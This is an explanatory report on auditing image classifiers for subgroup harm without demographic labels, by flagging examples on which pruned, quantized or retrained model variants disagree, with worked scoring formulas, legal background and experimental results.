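# Auditing a Model for Subgroup Harm Without Demographic Labels, Using Disagreement Among Model Variants

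## Why audit without demographic labels, and what a model variant is

An audit for subgroup harm checks whether a machine-learning model treats some groups of people worse than others, for example by making worse errors about them. The usual audit sorts test data by group and compares error rates, so it needs a record of each person's group, which many datasets lack. In 2020, researchers at Google proposed auditing without this record by making several versions of the same model, finding the examples on which the versions disagree, and having people inspect those examples.

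In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to decide whether the person in a picture is blond, using CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The network classified 94.73% of the test images correctly, but it missed 62.65% of the blond men, compared with 19.09% of the blond women. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports the same weakness in a classifier with ordinary training, which averaged over 90% accuracy on CelebA but classified only 45% of blond men correctly.

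The target label is the correct answer to the model's task, here "blond" or "not blond". Sex is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that an auditor uses to judge harm to a group. An attribute label records that characteristic for each example, as CelebA does by marking each photograph as male or not male. The network can classify hair color without attribute labels, but an auditor needs them to compare men with women.

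Three rates describe the errors. The error rate is the share of all examples that the model gets wrong. The false positive rate is the share of people who are not blond whom the model labels blond. The false negative rate is the share of blond people whom it labels not blond. Averaged over ten networks, Hooker and colleagues obtained these figures:

| | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5.30% | 2.37% | 7.15% |
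| False positive rate | 2.73% | 0.93% | 4.12% |
| False negative rate | 22.03% | 62.65% | 19.09% |

On the error rate alone, the network does better on men than on women, because so few men are blond. The three rates for men imply that about 23 in every 1,000 men in the test data have blond hair. The network misses about 15 of those 23 and wrongly labels about 9 of the other 977 as blond, making 24 errors in total. A rule that labelled every man "not blond" would make 23. Blond men are also scarce in the training data, at 0.85% of the images against 14% for blond women, so the network had few examples to learn from, and getting them wrong barely lowered its average accuracy.

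Misclassifying someone's hair colour does little harm. But a group that seldom appears with a particular target label can also occur in hiring or medical diagnosis, where a person the model misses loses out on a job or a treatment.

### Why attribute labels are missing

CelebA is unusual in having the labels needed to expose the problem. Paid annotators marked each of its roughly 200,000 faces for 40 attributes. Most organisations can't afford this, and Hooker and colleagues give cost and privacy as the two reasons attribute labels are so often unavailable. People may not want a company to record their race or health, even for a benign purpose.

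The law can also limit the use of demographic labels. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) loosened that restriction a little for bias testing by adding Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Previously, only providers of "high-risk" AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them, could rely on the Act to process such data to look for bias. The permission now extends to providers of other systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

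The permission is still narrow. The processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for finding and correcting the bias. No other party may have access to the sensitive data, which would make it awkward to bring in an outside auditor. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. The article does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

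Article 4a does not explain every missing label. The list of special categories reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page includes neither sex nor age, so the blond-hair audit would not need this permission, though ordinary data protection rules would still apply. The law may also change again. The AI Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. On the same day, the member states' governments agreed their position on separate changes to the data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

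Auditors who lack demographic labels usually either collect them or infer them from a proxy such as a name. US lending rules provide for both. *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions that include a lender's tests of its own compliance. For home loans, the CFPB requires lenders to ask for ethnicity, race and sex and, if the applicant declines to answer, to note them as far as possible from "visual observation or surname". Inferring labels this way is easy, but it puts some people in the wrong group. For example, a surname is poor evidence of ethnicity for anyone who acquired it by marriage.

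Even accurate labels cover only the attributes that somebody thought to record. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often choose subgroups because annotations for them happen to exist, and that coarse groups can hide a disparity. They describe a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex than for the other. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. The model was using chest drains and ECG wires as clues to disease, and the proportions of these objects differed between men and women in the data. Once researchers balanced the test images for those objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes. The sex labels were enough to reveal the gap, but they did not record the drains and wires that explained it.

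### Pruned, quantized and retrained models

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a label. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce errors on the training data. In an audit, the original model is called the baseline, and a variant is a compressed or retrained version of it. Developers often already have compressed variants because they shrink models to run on phones and other devices with little memory or power.

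Pruning compresses a network by setting a share of its weights, called the sparsity, to zero. At 90% sparsity, at most a tenth of the weights still contribute to a prediction. The common method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, which are assumed to contribute least. Hooker and colleagues pruned gradually, every 500 steps between step 1,000 and step 9,000 of a 10,000-step training run, to produce networks at six sparsities from 30% to 99%.

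Quantization keeps a model's weights but stores its numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so each weight is rounded to one of these values, and small differences between weights disappear. Hooker and colleagues quantized their networks after training in two ways. One method reduced the weights to 8 bits, and the other used 8-bit numbers for the whole calculation.

To retrain a model, the developer runs the same training procedure on the same data from a new random start. The new network is the same size and usually about as accurate, but it has different weights.

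Models with about the same accuracy can still give different answers about particular people. Suppose two hair-colour classifiers each get 950 of 1,000 images right. They agree on every image if they make the same 50 errors, but disagree on 100 images if their errors don't overlap. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity.

On CelebA, the first kind of quantization lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 94.65%, but the label that most of the networks chose changed on 404 images. Pruning to 30% sparsity raised accuracy slightly, to 94.75%, and changed the majority label on 555 images. In a task with two labels, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, so accuracy can stay almost the same when corrections and new errors cancel out. The corrections and the new errors may affect different groups of people.

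Model variants plausibly disagree more often on rare groups because there are few training examples to constrain their answers. Many settings of the weights fit those examples about equally well, so the answer depends on the random start or on which weights remain after pruning. When examples are plentiful, almost any successful training run arrives at the same answer. Hooker and colleagues argue that compression sacrifices performance on rare attributes to preserve overall performance. This mechanism is a hypothesis, and an attribute's frequency in the data is only indirect evidence for it.

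### Why the method counts votes

If one pruned network and one unpruned network disagree about a photograph, the cause may be the pruning or only their different random starts. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained 30 networks at every level of compression. A set of models trained in the same way from different random starts is a model population. Comparing a pruned population with an unpruned one, with 30 networks in each, requires training 60.

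The label that each network in a population predicts for an example counts as one vote. Suppose that 28 of 30 baseline networks label a photograph "not blond" and 2 label it "blond", while 13 pruned networks label it "not blond" and 17 label it "blond", so the majority label changes. If the pruned networks had instead split 17 to 13, the majority label would have stayed the same, even though eleven votes would have moved. The vote shares estimate how often a given training procedure leads to each label, which cannot be estimated from one network's prediction. Counting votes requires only each model's final label, so an auditor can do it without access to internal probabilities.

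### The proposal in four steps

As an audit procedure, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Obtain variants of the baseline by pruning, quantizing or retraining it, preferably enough of them to form populations.
2. Run the baseline and variant populations on the same examples and compare their predictions. These should be examples on which the models still make mistakes. If every model fits its training data perfectly, there is no disagreement on that data to find.
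3. Flag the examples with the most disagreement, either because the majority label changed or because the vote counts moved far.
4. Have people who know the domain inspect the flagged examples and annotate them, for instance with the attribute labels that the data lacked.

The first three steps use no attribute labels. According to Hooker and colleagues, this saves money and also means the auditor does not have to decide beforehand which attributes matter. A single list of flagged examples could reveal problems related to age, sex, or a combination such as older men.

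The fourth step reintroduces attribute labels, but for far fewer people. If an inspector in the EU records the apparent ethnic origin of identifiable people in the flagged photographs, that record would probably be special-category data, subject to the conditions of Article 4a.

### What a flag can mean

An auditor looking at a flagged photograph of a blond man needs separate evidence for each of three conclusions: that the model has difficulty classifying him, that the difficulty is due to his group, and that compression caused it.

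To test whether flagged examples are hard, the auditor checks whether models, including the baseline, get them wrong more often than other examples. This check requires only target labels. But a photograph can be hard because it is blurred, because the hair is somewhere between blond and brown, or because an annotator entered the wrong target label. A list full of such pictures would be useful for cleaning up the dataset, but the auditor would learn little from it about subgroup harm.

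To determine whether a flagged example belongs to a harmed group, the auditor needs attribute labels for both the flagged examples and a comparison sample. If 3% of the flagged photographs showed blond men, the auditor would need to compare that figure with their share of the whole dataset. The auditor would also have to show that the model makes more errors on blond men than on others, since a group can be flagged often without being misclassified often. Similarly, Alloula and colleagues note that many bias-reduction techniques that their developers call label-free still need subgroup annotations for validation or tuning. A flagged list can also leave out people whom the model harms. If all 60 networks label a blond man "not blond", the two populations agree about him, so no measure of disagreement will identify him.

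The uncompressed baseline already missed 62.65% of blond men, so most of the harm in this case came from the original training. To attribute harm to compression, an auditor has to show that a group's error rates rose from baseline to variant by more than retraining alone would produce. Chance can cause a lot of disagreement on close calls. If the training procedure is equally likely to give an image either label, two populations of 30 unpruned networks will have opposite majority labels for it about half the time, with ties broken at random. As a control, the auditor can train a second baseline population in the same way as the first, then compare the number of majority labels that differ between the two baselines with the number that differ between the first baseline and the pruned population.

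## How disagreement is scored, and what can be proved about the scores

An auditor with two model populations has two sets of vote counts for each example and needs a rule that turns them into a score. Two invented photographs show how much the choice of rule matters. A group of 30 baseline networks and a group of 30 pruned networks vote on whether the person in each photograph is blond. On image A, the baseline networks vote "not blond" by 30 to 0, and the pruned networks vote "not blond" by 20 to 10. On image B, the baseline networks vote "not blond" by 20 to 10, and the pruned networks vote "blond" by 20 to 10.

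Ten votes change on each image, which makes a unanimous verdict doubtful on image A and reverses the verdict on image B.

### Modal flips

The modal label is the label with the most votes in a population. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, flagged an image whenever the modal label of the pruned population differed from that of the baseline. They called such an image a Pruning Identified Exemplar (PIE). The 2020 paper by Hooker and colleagues kept the rule and renamed the result a Compression Identified Exemplar (CIE). If y₀ is the baseline's modal label and yₜ is the modal label at compression level t, the score is:

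modal flip = 1 if y₀ ≠ yₜ, and 0 otherwise

Image B scores 1 and image A scores 0.

The formula contains only votes, so an auditor needs neither attribute labels nor target labels to compute it. But without target labels, the score can't show whether a change was an improvement. If the person in image B really is blond, for example, pruning corrected a mistake. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) show that the change in accuracy equals the share of examples on which correctness changed, times (2f − 1), where f is the fraction of those changes that were improvements. If correctness changes on 40 out of 1,000 examples and 18 of those changes are improvements, accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. A disagreement score can help estimate how many examples changed, but counting the improvements requires target labels.

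Hooker and colleagues gave a reason in 2019 for counting the networks' votes instead of comparing the probabilities they output for each label. Deep networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. Compression can worsen calibration while changing very few answers. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) deleted the top six of 28 layers from a text classifier. Fewer than 1% of its decisions changed on material like its training data, but its average calibration error rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Rescaling the scores by a single number reversed most of that increase. A measure of distance between probabilities would have counted this change of scale as disagreement, even though hardly any answers changed.

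### Taxicab distance

The 2020 paper added a second score that takes account of how many votes moved. Let bᵢ be the number of baseline models that give an example label i, and vᵢ the number of variant models that do. The taxicab distance is:

d = Σ |bᵢ − vᵢ|

The sum runs over all the labels. The name comes from the distance a taxi drives on a street grid, which is the sum of the blocks in each direction. Image A scores |30 − 20| + |0 − 10| = 20, and image B scores |20 − 10| + |10 − 20| = 20. With N models on each side, scores range from 0 to 2N, here 60, and the maximum occurs when the two populations have no label in common. Like the modal flip, the distance uses neither attribute labels nor target labels.

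Dividing vote counts by N turns them into vote shares, which can be compared using total variation, or half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. For vote shares, that is ½ Σ |bᵢ/N − vᵢ/N|, or d/(2N), where d is the taxicab distance between the vote counts. Both images therefore have a total variation of 20/60, or one third. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, interpret total variation as the smallest fraction of probability that must be reassigned to turn the first distribution into the second. In an audit by votes, it is the smallest fraction of one population's votes that would have to change to match the other's, which is 10 out of 30 for each image.

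With two labels, the total variation is the size of the change in a person's chance of receiving a given label. Suppose a company deploys one network drawn at random from the baseline population, and later replaces it with one drawn at random from the pruned population. The chance of being labeled "blond" rises from zero to one in three for the person in image A, and from one in three to two in three for the person in image B. The total variation is therefore one third for each image.

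### Why Jaccard distance gives the same ranking

Hooker and colleagues also considered the weighted Jaccard distance, a common way of comparing collections in which items can occur more than once. It divides the overlap between the two sets of votes by their combined extent, and subtracts the result from 1:

J = 1 − Σ min(bᵢ, vᵢ) / Σ max(bᵢ, vᵢ)

For image A the minimums add up to 20 and the maximums to 40, so J is 0.5. Image B gives the same sums and the same score. The appendix to the 2020 paper proves that this is no accident, and that the two distances always put examples in the same order. The argument is short:

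1. For any two numbers, the larger minus the smaller equals their absolute difference. Summed over the labels, Σ max − Σ min = d. The Jaccard distance is therefore d / Σ max.
2. Each population casts N votes, so Σ max + Σ min = 2N. Adding this to the first equation and halving gives Σ max = N + d/2.
3. Substituting, J = d / (N + d/2) = 2d / (2N + d).
4. The last expression equals 2 − 4N / (2N + d). As d grows, the fraction being subtracted shrinks, so J grows too.

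Taxicab distance and Jaccard distance therefore always rank examples in the same order, with the same ties. An auditor who computes both learns nothing from finding that they flag the same images.

The proof assumes that both populations have N models. If the sizes differed, the two rankings would still agree, since step 2 needs only the total number of votes, but both would be misleading. Suppose there are 30 baseline networks and 10 variants. If all 40 label a photograph "not blond", the raw taxicab distance is |30 − 10| + |0 − 0| = 20. If the baseline networks split 20 to 10 and the variants all still choose "not blond", the distance is |20 − 10| + |10 − 0| = 20, the same score despite substantial disagreement. An auditor with populations of unequal size should convert votes to shares before comparing them.

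### Two scores from information theory

Evaluations of compressed language models often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, with shares pᵢ and qᵢ, it is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits, and a label with pᵢ = 0 contributes nothing. The result depends on the order of the two distributions. For image A, the divergence of the baseline from the pruned population is log₂(1.5), about 0.58 bits. The divergence of the pruned population from the baseline is infinite, because one third of the pruned networks predict "blond" and no baseline network does, so the formula divides one third by zero.

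This happens often with vote counts, because a population of networks that gets 95% of its answers right votes unanimously on many images. If the baseline networks vote 30 to 0 on an image, the divergence of the pruned votes from the baseline votes is infinite whether one pruned network disagrees or all 30 do. Measuring in the opposite direction causes the same problem on images where the pruned networks are unanimous and the baseline networks are not.

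A common remedy for zeros is to add a small imaginary vote to every label, but the score then depends on the size of that vote. For image A, adding one vote per label gives 0.82 bits, half a vote gives 1.11 and a tenth of a vote gives 1.84. Language models rarely give a word zero probability, but Qamar and colleagues still avoid KL divergence for them because it has no upper limit and mismatches on very unlikely words can dominate it.

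Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the zeros by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. With M = ½(P + Q), it is:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M has a positive share for every label that either population uses, so the formula never divides by zero. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) notes that the result is always defined, has an upper limit, does not depend on the order of P and Q, and is zero only when they are equal. In bits, it ranges from 0 to 1.

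Jensen–Shannon divergence also equals the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q, which is easier to calculate by hand. Entropy, H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how evenly the votes spread. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 bit for an even split between two labels. For image A, M is 5/6 to 1/6, with an entropy of 0.650. The two populations have entropies of 0 and 0.918, which average 0.459, so the divergence is about 0.19 bits. For image B, M is an even split with an entropy of 1, and both populations have an entropy of 0.918, so the divergence is about 0.08 bits.

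| Score | Image A (30/0 to 20/10) | Image B (20/10 to 10/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Modal flip | No | Yes |
| Taxicab distance | 20 | 20 |
| Total variation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weighted Jaccard distance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.19 bits | 0.08 bits |
| KL, baseline from pruned | 0.58 bits | 0.33 bits |
| KL, pruned from baseline | Infinite | 0.33 bits |

Only image B has a modal flip, Jensen–Shannon divergence is more than twice as high for image A, and taxicab distance is the same for both. Briët and Harremoës prove that, with two labels and a fixed total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence is highest when one distribution is unanimous, as with A, and lowest when the two are mirror images, as with B. With three labels it can be higher still. If the votes on an image move from 20/10/0 to 20/0/10, the taxicab distance is again 20 and the modal label stays the same, but the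 divergence is 0.33 bits.

One reason to rank image A first is that its result is harder to explain by chance. If pruning made no difference, the 60 votes on an image would be divided at random into two groups of 30. All ten "blond" votes on image A would fall in the same group in about one of every 1,250 random splits. A split at least as uneven as image B's would occur about once in 50. Jensen–Shannon divergence tracks this kind of evidence because, multiplied by a constant, it is the statistic in a standard test of whether two sets of counts share a source. Image A is therefore better evidence that pruning changed something, even though the majority vote changed only on image B.

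The entropy formula extends to more than two populations as the entropy of the average minus the average entropy. *DISCO* (2025) applies this version to many models at once, and proves a lower bound on it that grows with the square of total variation and an upper bound proportional to total variation. An auditor with networks at six sparsities could use this formula to give each image one score instead of six.

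Qamar and colleagues prove that merging labels can never increase total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. Merging can, however, create a modal flip. For example, if the votes for "blond", "brown" and "black" go from 14/13/3 to 16/11/3, the modal label is "blond" both times. If the last two labels are merged into "not blond", the votes go from 14/16 to 16/14, so the modal label changes. The taxicab distance is 4 in both versions. The set of modal flips thus depends partly on how finely someone divided the labels before the audit.

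### How far votes must move before a label flips

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that if the top label changes, the total variation distance is at least half the baseline's margin, which is the gap between its two leading labels.

To prove it, let i be the baseline's top label and j the variant's. Write p for the baseline's shares and q for the variant's. The margin is at most pᵢ − pⱼ, because j is either the baseline's runner-up or a label further behind. Since j now leads, qⱼ − qᵢ is zero or more, and adding it can only make the total larger:

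margin ≤ (pᵢ − pⱼ) + (qⱼ − qᵢ) = (pᵢ − qᵢ) + (qⱼ − pⱼ)

The first bracket on the right is the share that label i lost, and the second is the share that label j gained. Total variation equals both the sum of all the losses and the sum of all the gains, so neither bracket can exceed it. The margin is therefore at most twice the total variation.

Multiplying both sides of the inequality by N restates it in votes. The baseline's vote margin is N times its margin in shares, and the taxicab distance is 2N times the total variation. A modal flip therefore needs a taxicab distance at least as large as the baseline's vote margin. A distance of 20 was enough to flip image B, which had a margin of 10, but no rearrangement at that distance could have flipped image A, which had a margin of 30.

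Keeping the term qⱼ − qᵢ, which the proof discards, gives a stronger bound. The term is at least as large as the variant's own margin, so a modal flip requires a taxicab distance of at least the sum of the two margins. Image B's distance is exactly this minimum, 10 + 10 = 20.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) contains a bound of the same kind for logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In this case, the image is altered while the model stays fixed. If the label flips, the margin between the top two logits was at most √2 times the length of the change in the vector of logits. The algebra uses only the logits before and after the change, so it would hold equally well for a baseline and its compressed copy. According to the paper, checking that large-margin images do not flip cannot validate the bound, because the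 proof already guarantees that result. Felicio found that the lemma held at all 2.76 million flipped positions in a large set of language-model comparisons, which mainly suggests that the measurements were sound.

The lemma sets a minimum distance for a modal flip, and that minimum is tiny when the vote is close. With 30 networks a side and two labels, a vote of 16–14 becomes 14–16 when two networks switch labels, which is a flip with a taxicab distance of 4. But a vote can also go from 30–0 to 16–14, a distance of 28, without a flip. With ten labels, the distance can reach 52 out of 60 without a flip, because a unanimous label can fall to 4 votes and remain the modal label if no other label gets more than 3.

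Modal flips are therefore more common on images where the baseline's margin was already small. Khan and Tiwari found the same tendency in single models. When they rounded a classifier's weights to 8 bits, the flipped item had the smaller baseline margin in about 99% of random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped item. The figure fell to 72% when they removed a quarter of the attention heads, a much more destructive change.

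This matters for harmed groups because an error rate does not show the vote margins behind it. The baseline networks on CelebA missed 62.65% of blond men on average. If about 63% of the networks misclassify each photograph of a blond man, a typical vote is 19 to 11, and a modest shift would flip it. If instead every network misclassifies the same 63% of the photographs and none misclassifies the rest, all the votes are unanimous, and a modal flip would need at least half the networks to change their answer on a photograph. Both cases give the same false negative rate but very different lists of flagged examples.

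Felicio also uses the lemma to limit how many examples can flip in total. For any margin m, measured in votes, images with a baseline margin below m might all flip. The others can flip only if their taxicab distance is at least m, and the share of images with a distance that large is at most the mean distance divided by m. If 2% of images have a margin below 12 and the mean taxicab distance is 0.6, then at most 2% + 0.6/12, or 7%, can be modal flips. This upper bound is a poor forecast, since the compressed language models that Felicio measured usually had far fewer flips than it allows.

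### How much disagreement chance produces

An auditor needs to compare each score with the disagreement that two identically trained populations would show by chance. The figures in this table are this report's own calculations from the binomial distribution, not published results. They assume 30 independent networks in each population, two labels, and no difference between the two training procedures.

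| Chance that any one network votes "blond" | Populations with opposite strict majorities | Expected taxicab distance (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 6.2 |
| 60% | 16% | 6.0 |
| 70% | 1.3% | 5.6 |
| 90% | Practically never | 3.6 |

In the top row, a population of 30 coin-tossers ties at 15 to 15 about 14.4% of the time, so each side has a strict majority 42.8% of the time. The chance that two populations have opposite strict majorities is 2 × 0.428², or about 37%. Breaking ties at random would raise it to 50%. The number of "blond" votes differs by about 3.1 on average between the two populations, and the taxicab distance counts each difference twice, once for each label.

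When an image really is a coin toss, a modal flip is weak evidence of anything. If about 1,500 of the roughly 20,000 CelebA test images were coin tosses, chance alone would produce as many flips as the 555 seen at 30% sparsity. The control comparison between two baseline populations would show whether chance did produce that many.

The background level differs between the two scores. Chance flips occur mostly on close calls and disappear once the networks clearly favor one answer. Taxicab distance has a smaller background that affects more images, and it is still between 3 and 4 on an image where nine networks in ten agree. A distance of 20 is well above that, and even a coin-toss image reaches 20 or more by chance only 1.3% of the time. In a large test set with many such images, though, this could still put dozens of them on the list.

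Training more networks reduces the noise in the distance between two populations. On an image where each network is equally likely to predict either of two labels, the expected total variation is about 0.18 with 10 networks per population, 0.10 with 30 and 0.06 with 100. Larger populations do not reduce chance flips in the majority label on such an image, and the frequency of these flips rises towards one half as ties become rarer. They do, however, narrow the range of images that count as close calls.

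The arithmetic also assumes that the variant networks are independent of the baseline networks. That holds when an auditor trains both populations from new random starts, as Hooker and colleagues did for pruning. If the auditor instead quantizes the 30 baseline networks, each variant gives most of the same answers as the network it came from, and chance has a much smaller effect.

An auditor can compare a single trained model with its own compressed copy. Khan and Tiwari measured the noise in this comparison by rerunning the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped or ordered differently. None of its 2,294 decisions changed, so they could attribute even a few flips to compression. They note that all the runs used the same machine and software, and that a different setup might add noise. However, such a comparison covers only one particular network.

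### Choosing between a flip and a distance

A modal flip is a yes-or-no measure, and the auditor can't choose how many examples it flags. On CelebA it flagged between 404 and 8,754, depending on the compression. An auditor with time to inspect only 200 photographs can't tell from the flips which of the 8,754 to open first. Flips are easy to interpret, though, at least for a company that uses the majority vote of several networks, because they identify the people whose outcome changed. For a company that deploys a single network, the distance is the better guide because it measures how much the probability of each outcome changed.

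Taxicab distance ranks every example, so the auditor can cut the list to fit a budget. A cut at the 99th percentile always yields 1% of the data, even if compression did nothing and the top of the ranking is all noise, so the length of the list carries no information. The background level suggests a minimum distance worth looking at, but no distance marks the point where a problem begins.

The ranking is also coarser than it looks. Because the two populations cast equal numbers of votes, every vote that one label loses is gained by another, so the distance is always an even number. With 30 networks a side it can take only 31 values, from 0 to 60, so a test set of 20,000 images must contain large ties. In the 2020 experiments, Hooker and colleagues broke them at random. Suppose 150 images score above 24 and 300 score exactly 24. An auditor who can inspect only 200 images would then choose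 50 of the 300 at random, and a colleague repeating the audit would see a different 50. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can take up to 241 values with two labels, would break many of these ties by ranking images higher when one population was close to unanimous. An auditor who cares more about changed verdicts could instead put the modal flips first among tied images.

None of these scores works on training data that every model fits perfectly, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit for both of their scores. Distances between the networks' probabilities might still separate the images, since two networks can give the same answer with different confidence, but using them brings back the calibration problem that led Hooker and colleagues to count votes. To audit the training data by votes, the auditor would have to hold out part of it, train both populations on the rest, score the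 held-out part, and repeat until every image has been held out and scored.

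## Experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10: which images change label

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) first tried the modal flip in *Selective Brain Damage*, comparing pruned and unpruned networks on two standard image collections. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "bathtub" and "rock crab", and CIFAR-10 sorts much smaller pictures into ten, such as "dog" and "truck". Their 2021 revision, retitled *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, added quantized networks. These classes are not protected groups, so the experiments can't show whether flags find people whom a model harms, but they do show what else gets flagged and give some idea of how much of the flagged list is due to chance.

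For each setting, the team trained 30 networks independently, using ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a "wide" relative of it for CIFAR-10. They pruned during training to sparsities of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The first version of the paper also included 10%. The three quantization schemes came after training. The mildest, float16, stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The other two are the 8-bit methods described earlier, one for the weights alone and one, called fixed-point, for the whole calculation. The 2021 results for ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images, were:

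| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruning | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruning | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruning | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruning | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| float16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

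At 90% pruning, the flagged images make up 10.27% of the ImageNet test set. On CIFAR-10, a much easier task, they make up 2.16%, or 216 of 10,000 images.

### Which classes lose more than their share

The third column of the table comes from a separate test, which uses target labels to measure accuracy on whole classes. The null hypothesis is that each class's accuracy shifts by the same number of points as overall accuracy. If pruning lowers a network's overall accuracy by four points, for example, the null hypothesis predicts that every class loses four points, but a few classes might instead lose far more.

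To test this for one class, Hooker and colleagues took each network's accuracy on that class and subtracted the network's overall accuracy. This gives 30 numbers for the baseline population and 30 for the compressed one. They compared the two sets with Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between the averages by the scatter within each set:

t = (x̄ₜ − x̄₀) / √(sₜ²/30 + s₀²/30)

x̄ is the average of a set, s² is its variance, and the subscripts t and 0 stand for the compressed and baseline populations. The test does not assume that the two populations have equal variances. If a gap this large would arise less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, the class counts as significantly affected.

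In the 2019 results at 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by 4.1 points, but accuracy on the class "muzzle" fell by 16.9 points and accuracy on "CD player" rose by 4.7. Relative to the overall change, 337 classes did better and 245 did worse, but the relative losses were larger than the gains. *Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020) documented imbalances of this kind across more than 100,000 pruned image classifiers.

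With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, about 50 classes should pass the test by chance even if compression has no effect. The 58 classes under float16 are close to that number, and the 68 under 30% pruning are not far above it. The counts of 170 and 637 are too high to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, no level of pruning affected more than two of the ten classes.

The test accounts for random variation between training runs but not for the choice of test images. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so a single photograph that all 30 networks stop recognizing lowers the accuracy for its class by two percentage points. Another 50 photographs of muzzles might give a different result. An auditor who has attribute labels could run the same test on groups of people instead of classes, but it would be least reliable for the groups with the fewest test images, which are often the ones of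 most concern.

### Are the flagged images hard?

The unpruned networks were much less accurate on the flagged images. On ImageNet they correctly classified 76.75% of a random sample and 81.20% of the unflagged images, but only 39.81% of the images flagged at 90% pruning. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.89% to 50.71% on the images flagged at 90% pruning, and to 43.64% on those flagged at 70%. The CIFAR-10 figures rest on little data, since the two sets of flagged images contain 216 and 137 images. *What Does a Pruned Deep Neural Network "Forget"?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2020), a workshop version of the paper, describes drawing samples of 1,024 images for this comparison, more than either set contains.

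The ImageNet images flagged at the lightest pruning level, 10% sparsity, were the hardest for the baseline networks, which classified only 26.14% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning first erodes performance on the images that networks find most challenging. But the way images are flagged could also explain the result. An image is flagged when the baseline and pruned networks have different modal labels, at most one of which can be correct. Accuracy on such images has to be low unless pruning has overturned a large majority for the correct label. Light pruning seldom does that, so it mostly flags images on which the baseline networks were closely divided. Heavy pruning does it more often, which adds easier images to the list.

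Retraining without compression provides a check on this. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same kind of network repeatedly and compared the runs in pairs. Two ImageNet networks, each about 76% accurate, disagreed on 15.22% of the test images. They disagreed on 5.87% of the images that one network classified correctly and on 44.77% of those it got wrong. Weighted by accuracy, these rates imply that about 4.5 of the 15.2 percentage points come from images the network classified correctly, so it is correct on only about 29% of the images on which the two disagree. For CIFAR-10, where two runs disagreed on 5.72% of images, the same calculation gives 43%.

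Hooker and colleagues' baseline networks scored 26% and 43% on the images flagged at 10% sparsity. The match with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results is partly luck, because they used different networks and compared single networks instead of majority votes. Even so, the match means an auditor could get an equally hard list of images by retraining a model without compressing it. Low accuracy on the flagged images confirms that they are hard, but it is not evidence that pruning made them hard.

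### What people saw in the flagged images

To find out why these images are hard, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers from an industry research lab to look at 1,230 ImageNet photographs, a balanced mix of flagged and unflagged ones. The volunteers did not know which were which. They answered yes-or-no questions about each photograph, such as whether it showed a single object and whether its label was accurate. The 2021 version gives these shares:

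| What the volunteers reported | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate target label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Fine-grained distinction between labels | 43.55% | 8.9% |

An inadequate label is one that nobody could infer from the picture. For example, one photograph labeled "restaurant" shows a plate of food, cropped so closely that it could have been taken anywhere. A picture with several objects may have more than one correct label, as with a barber chair in a barber shop. Fine-grained distinctions are those between similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab.

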